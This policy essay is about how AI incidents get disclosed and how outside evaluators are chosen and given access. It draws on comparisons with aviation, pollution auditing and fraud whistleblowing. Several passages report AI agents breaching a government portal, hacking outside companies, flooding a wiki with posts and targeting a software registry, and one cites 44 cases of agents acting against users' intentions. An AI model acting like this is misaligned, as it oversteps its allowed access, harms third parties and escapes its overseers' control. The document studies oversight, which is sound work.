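An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare statistics portal in June. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the government, then emailed a general public inbox. The government learned of the breach in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI later apologised and accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. Under a rule with separate deadlines for an initial notice and a full report, OpenAI would not have had to choose between giving early notice and finishing its investigation first.

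Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test by an outside lab. It did so only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. This delay does not show how quickly Google told the companies or any regulator.

Outside researchers exposed two other incidents. In one, OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers reconstructed deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, which OpenAI did not maintain, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode.

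OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki incident for weeks, according to Reuters reporting cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. OpenAI said the incident had looked like a research finding, whereas the Hugging Face attack had security consequences for another company. It also said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting such behaviour. The distinction is reasonable, but the claim about standards is only partly right, because OpenAI had signed the European code, which sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents.

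The other incident involved RubyGems, a registry of software packages. Independent researchers alleged that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the attempted attack. On 18 September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quoted a Commission spokesperson confirming that the EU's AI Office knew about the incident but had received no formal report. OpenAI had not reported the wiki episode to the office either.

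A regulator relying on formal reports would have missed both cases. Neither proves that OpenAI broke the law, since both may fall short of a "serious incident".

OpenAI notified the AI Office about Hugging Face. The office judged the notice insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that by mid-October the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations.

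The AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of the most powerful models had to answer extra questions about Article 55. The office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other developers' models. These channels could give the office evidence from outside the developer, which it needs to detect incidents the developer never reported.

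In September OpenAI set itself deadlines of six business days to publish a case that is ready for disclosure and 12 to publish one that needs a minor investigation. Any employee can flag a case, and employees who think a case should be public can appeal to senior leaders if colleagues overrule them.

The plan is better than having no deadlines, especially as it favours disclosure when an incident's significance is uncertain. But OpenAI decides which track each case goes on, and complex cases involving third parties generally go on a slower one. Disclosure of attacks on other organisations is therefore likely to take longest, although OpenAI says it may issue an initial notice before it finishes investigating.

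Constantin notes that the first six cases all involved unreleased research models or training runs. The earliest dated from October 2025 and became public about 11 months later. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

### The case against compulsory reports

One objection to broad rules is that they would overwhelm regulators with trivial reports. The FDA had this problem with familiar device malfunctions. Accepting summaries was a sensible way to save time, but the FDA was wrong to hide them from the public. An AI regulator could accept a one-line entry for each minor incident, require a full report only for serious ones, and publish the numbers of both. Companies would then gain less by arguing that an incident isn't serious, because minor incidents would be counted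 too.

Companies also worry that their reports will help people sue them. California's suit against OpenAI covers the Hugging Face attack, which the company had already disclosed. Exempting reports from public-records requests gives developers limited protection, since the reports may go to the official who can seek penalties. Illinois, for example, requires developers to send them directly to the attorney general.

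Pilots can report safety incidents to NASA instead of directly to their regulator. A similar body could collect reports of AI near misses and remove identifying details, while companies would still report serious harm directly to the authorities. Reporting should not bring full immunity, because a company that causes damage through carelessness should still be held responsible. Even pilots get no protection after an accident. A sensible compromise would be to waive fines for companies that promptly report unintentional near misses and keep them for companies that hide incidents.

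A more difficult objection is that a duty to report incidents can discourage developers from monitoring their agents, just as disclosure rules can discourage testing. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to follow safety frameworks that describe how they identify critical safety incidents, but a vague framework could permit weak monitoring. The European duty to track outside sources helps, but it would not reveal an incident that happened entirely on the company's own computers, so regulators would also need to set minimum standards for monitoring.

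There is some evidence from Denmark that compulsory reporting need not discourage candour. In 2001 a Danish law required air traffic controllers to report safety incidents, but kept the reports confidential and protected the controllers who filed them from punishment. Denmark's air traffic service received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. The law changed both the duty to report and the protections, so the increase does not show which mattered more. Individual controllers also have different incentives from a company preparing to sell shares or launch a product.

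Aviation incident reports in Denmark rose 65-fold without a matching rise in danger. Reports can increase even when incidents decrease. If companies report 20% of 100 incidents one year and 60% of 80 incidents the next, the number of reports rises from 20 to 48 while the number of incidents falls by 20.

A regulator can distinguish better reporting from worse safety by comparing the reports with incidents that outsiders found independently. If companies had already reported two out of ten such incidents in the first year and six out of ten in the second, reporting has probably improved. The regulator can also check when the incidents happened. Most of the cases OpenAI published in September and October had happened months earlier, so the burst of reports is poor evidence that its models were getting worse that autumn. A regulator that treated the extra reports as a sign of failure would give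 other companies a reason to send fewer.

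## Who appoints the checker and what the checker may see

Regulators can test a company's incident reports against outside evidence, but an incident that never leaves the company's own computers produces hardly any, so someone has to go in and look for it. The company often chooses this checker and decides what they may see, so the checker can miss the same incidents that outsiders miss.

### Four powers over a check

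Suppose the company that ran 20 safety tests and published only the 16 passes brings in an outside evaluator. It could use any of four powers to keep the failures hidden:

| Power | How the company could use it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the checker | It hires an evaluator known for rechecking published results and going no further. |
| Setting the scope | It asks only whether the 16 published scores are accurate. |
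| Selecting the data | It hands over the logs of the 16 passes. |
| Approving the report | The evaluator finds the four failures, and the company cuts that paragraph. |

Nobody has to lie in any of these cases. An evaluator who never asked about other tests has vouched for nothing false.

A checker paid by the company it checks has a financial reason not to ask about missing records. If an evaluator earns $300,000 a year from a company and expects to lose the contract if it reports a missing test, it stands to earn $1.5 million by staying silent for five years. Financial auditors face a similar choice. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, found that auditors who exposed a client's fraud were more likely to lose that client than other auditors were. They found no significant evidence that the whistleblowing auditors won more business elsewhere.

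Readers of AI evaluations rarely learn about such ties. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports, some written by developers, and 17 contained nothing on how the company selected or paid the evaluators.

### Auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit, from an auditor whom the plant hires and pays. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test an alternative for two years. They put about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, under new rules:

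1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, initially 45,000 rupees. Plants under the old rules reported paying about 24,000, which was less than a proper audit usually cost.
3. Independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had matched the repeats.

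The team also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old rules. For particulates from boiler chimneys, auditors had reported 7% of these plants above the legal limit, but 59% were above it in the repeat readings. Auditors had reported 73% of plants just under the limit (75% to 100% of it), compared with 19% in the repeat readings.

Under the old rules, 29% of readings across all pollutants falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new rules cut these false readings by about 80%. Plants responded by reducing their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which stood to lose the most from accurate reports.

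Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more honestly under the new ones. This is good evidence that the incentives mattered, and not just the choice of auditors. The plants got all the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. For instance, repeat checks do little if a plant can still reward lenient auditors by rehiring them.

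The experiment measured false readings, not missing ones, and its evidence on omission is less encouraging. In the first year, 70% of plants under the new rules filed an audit, compared with 74% under the old ones. In the second year, the figures were 70% and 64%. Neither difference was statistically significant, so there is no clear evidence that more honest auditors led more plants to file. Some of the missing plants had closed or did not qualify for an audit, but others chose to risk a penalty.

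The repeat checks could also miss omissions, because the colleges measured the same pollutants in the same places as the auditor and would not have noticed a chimney that the auditor had skipped. To find omissions, they would have had to choose where to measure from a separate list of the plant's chimneys and drains. Random assignment and independent pay should still help, because an auditor whom the plant cannot dismiss risks less by asking what is missing, but the auditor also needs the right to look for it.

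### People who already know

Employees who ran a test don't have to search for it to know that it's missing from the records. Dyck and colleagues studied who first exposed 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees accounted for 17%, the media and industry regulators for 13% each, auditors for 10% and the SEC for 7%. The employees' share may be too low, since an employee's secret tip to a journalist would count as a discovery by the media.

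These percentages describe only the frauds that somebody discovered. In a later paper, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, the same economists estimated that only about a third of frauds come to light in normal times. They based this estimate on the 2002 collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen, which forced its clients to find new auditors and brought them extra scrutiny.

More recent figures also favour insiders. In a 2024 study by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, tips exposed 43% of cases, and more than half of the tips came from employees. External audits exposed 3%. Most cases in the study involved people stealing from their own employer, so the figures are weaker evidence about companies that mislead outsiders.

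Rewards seem to make employees more willing to report fraud. Under the US False Claims Act, someone who exposes a fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of frauds in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills, but only 14% in other industries. The gap remained after they controlled for other differences between industries. Successful claimants in their sample collected $46.7 million on average.

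Legal protection alone looked much weaker. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which gave corporate whistleblowers new protection against retaliation, made a difference, although their data ended in 2004. Of the employees who had given their names, 82% alleged that they were fired, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

Congress added rewards to securities law in 2010. California's SB 53 gives some AI company staff protection without a reward:

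| | US securities law | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Anyone who reports a possible securities violation to the SEC; protection against retaliation is for employees | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents |
| What they can report | A possible breach of securities law | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 |
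| Reward | 10–30% of the money collected, if penalties exceed $1 million | None |
| Anonymity | Available through a lawyer | Available through an internal channel that large developers must provide |

SB 53 does not protect an engineer who knows about a deleted test but has no safety role. California's general whistleblower law may help, but only if the engineer reasonably believes that the company broke the law. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, also without offering a reward.

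AI company staff have therefore received the kind of help with the weaker track record. A reward could attract flimsy complaints or tempt someone to delay reporting until the damage, and the payout, had grown. But many of them own shares in their employer, so reporting a serious failure could cost them much more than their salary.

### Records that nobody has to make

A whistleblower's account is easier to confirm if the documents still exist. US law allows up to 20 years in prison for destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation, and auditors of public companies must keep their working papers for seven years. SB 53 requires developers to keep for five years any information they redact from published documents.

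These rules protect only records that someone has made. If a tester tries a dangerous prompt in a window that saves nothing, then describes the result to a manager over the phone, there is no record to keep or destroy. A developer that never documented a failed test has redacted nothing, so the five-year rule doesn't apply. Strict penalties for destroying records could encourage staff to write less down.

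The SEC has a better rule for securities brokers, which requires them to create certain records, such as a note of each customer's order, as well as keep them. A missing note is therefore a violation in itself, and the regulator does not have to prove that anyone destroyed it. An equivalent rule for AI would require developers to record the start and outcome of every safety test they might rely on.

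### What AI companies let evaluators see

In 2025 AI companies kept most of the four powers. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for leading developers, said its members use outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves each company to decide when a check is needed. OpenAI also made the final decision about which outside testers' findings appeared in its system cards.

Evaluators got to see more in 2026. In March, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared an unredacted version of the report and other materials. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced broader, "employee-like access" for a team from METR, the nonprofit that also took part in the OpenAI investigation.

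Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked under terms that predated the announcement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had much fuller access. The table compares both with the OpenAI investigation by Wijk and colleagues and with draft EU rules described by the Future of Life Institute (2026):

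| | Choosing the checker | Setting the scope | Selecting the data | Approving the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI investigation, August | By agreement | Seven agreed questions, dates set by OpenAI | OpenAI searched for the transcripts | OpenAI could redact non-public information; readers would know if it made important cuts |
| Misalignment review, October | By agreement | One section of Anthropic's report | Anthropic's internal report only | Anthropic could redact anything or block publication |
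| R&D assessment, November | By agreement | How far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research | Private report and extensive other non-public data | Anthropic could redact non-public information; METR could disclose that it had |
| Draft EU rules | European Commission | European Commission | Could include model weights, infrastructure and anything employees can access | European Commission |

Anthropic had the most power over the misalignment review, but it made no redactions and METR changed no conclusions. In the November assessment, Anthropic had narrower power but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, probably because METR had seen far more that was worth hiding. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers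 at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

METR's access also exposed a difference between two versions of one report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate but left out how uncertain that estimate was, and only someone who had read both versions could have noticed the omission.

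Redaction rights did not stop METR from disagreeing in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Evaluators can also depend on a company without taking its money. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for this work. METR also turns down donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free computing credit from developers and needs their permission for internal access. Of the 15 model evaluation reports METR lists, 12 were partnerships with developers. The other three had no company involvement and covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone could download.

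Anthropic's standard is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. One evaluator it has named, the consulting firm Accenture, also has a large commercial partnership with Anthropic. Readers of Accenture's findings should be told how it keeps its evaluation work separate from that partnership.

### Negotiated access or access by right

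Negotiated access can be quick. OpenAI let investigators in while its own inquiry was still running, whereas a legal dispute over access could have taken months. Companies may also share more with people they trust. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models and extensive non-public information for a May 2026 report. That report documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

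Trade secrets and security are further arguments for negotiation. They are reasons to choose evaluators carefully and protect what those evaluators see, but they don't require the company to do the choosing. Anthropic points out that details of its computing power and training are commercially sensitive, and that other information could help malicious actors. Each additional person with access to a model's weights also increases the risk of a leak.

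Negotiated access is weak because the company can refuse it, and a company with something serious to hide has the most reason to refuse. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back also has a reason to be tactful.

A right of access removes the company's power to refuse. The AI Act mentions access through a developer's software interface and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The draft rules would specify that this includes weights, infrastructure and the access that employees have. The Future of Life Institute argues that this would reduce the risk of long legal battles, and that tests through the interface alone cannot reveal some dangers. The EU's AI Office would still need enough skilled staff or outside experts to use this access well.

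Legal access also needs to cover the right material. After the Hugging Face attack, METR asked that investigators be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search training data for similar incidents. Searching training data is especially useful for finding omissions, because it could turn up incidents that the company never listed.

Tech Policy Press published a proposal for AI companies to pay into a common assessment fund. The Frontier Model Forum would bring together the fund's founding members and supply the first money. This resembles Gujarat's central pool, but the Gujarat experiment also stopped plants from choosing their auditors. If the Forum also chose the assessors, the developers would collectively keep the power to choose who assesses them.

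Even if a checker has all four powers, the public still has to rely on the checker's judgment. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, considers this a serious problem because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An auditor can compare accounts with established rules, but an evaluator of these risks may have to interpret the evidence with little guidance. Cotra therefore wants the evidence itself published so that other researchers can dispute the evaluator's interpretation.

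In a workable compromise, the law would guarantee a minimum and leave companies free to offer more. A regulator would appoint the evaluator and set the basic questions, and the evaluator would choose which records to examine. The company could ask for redactions, but the published report would mark each one, and a second independent party would see the redacted material.
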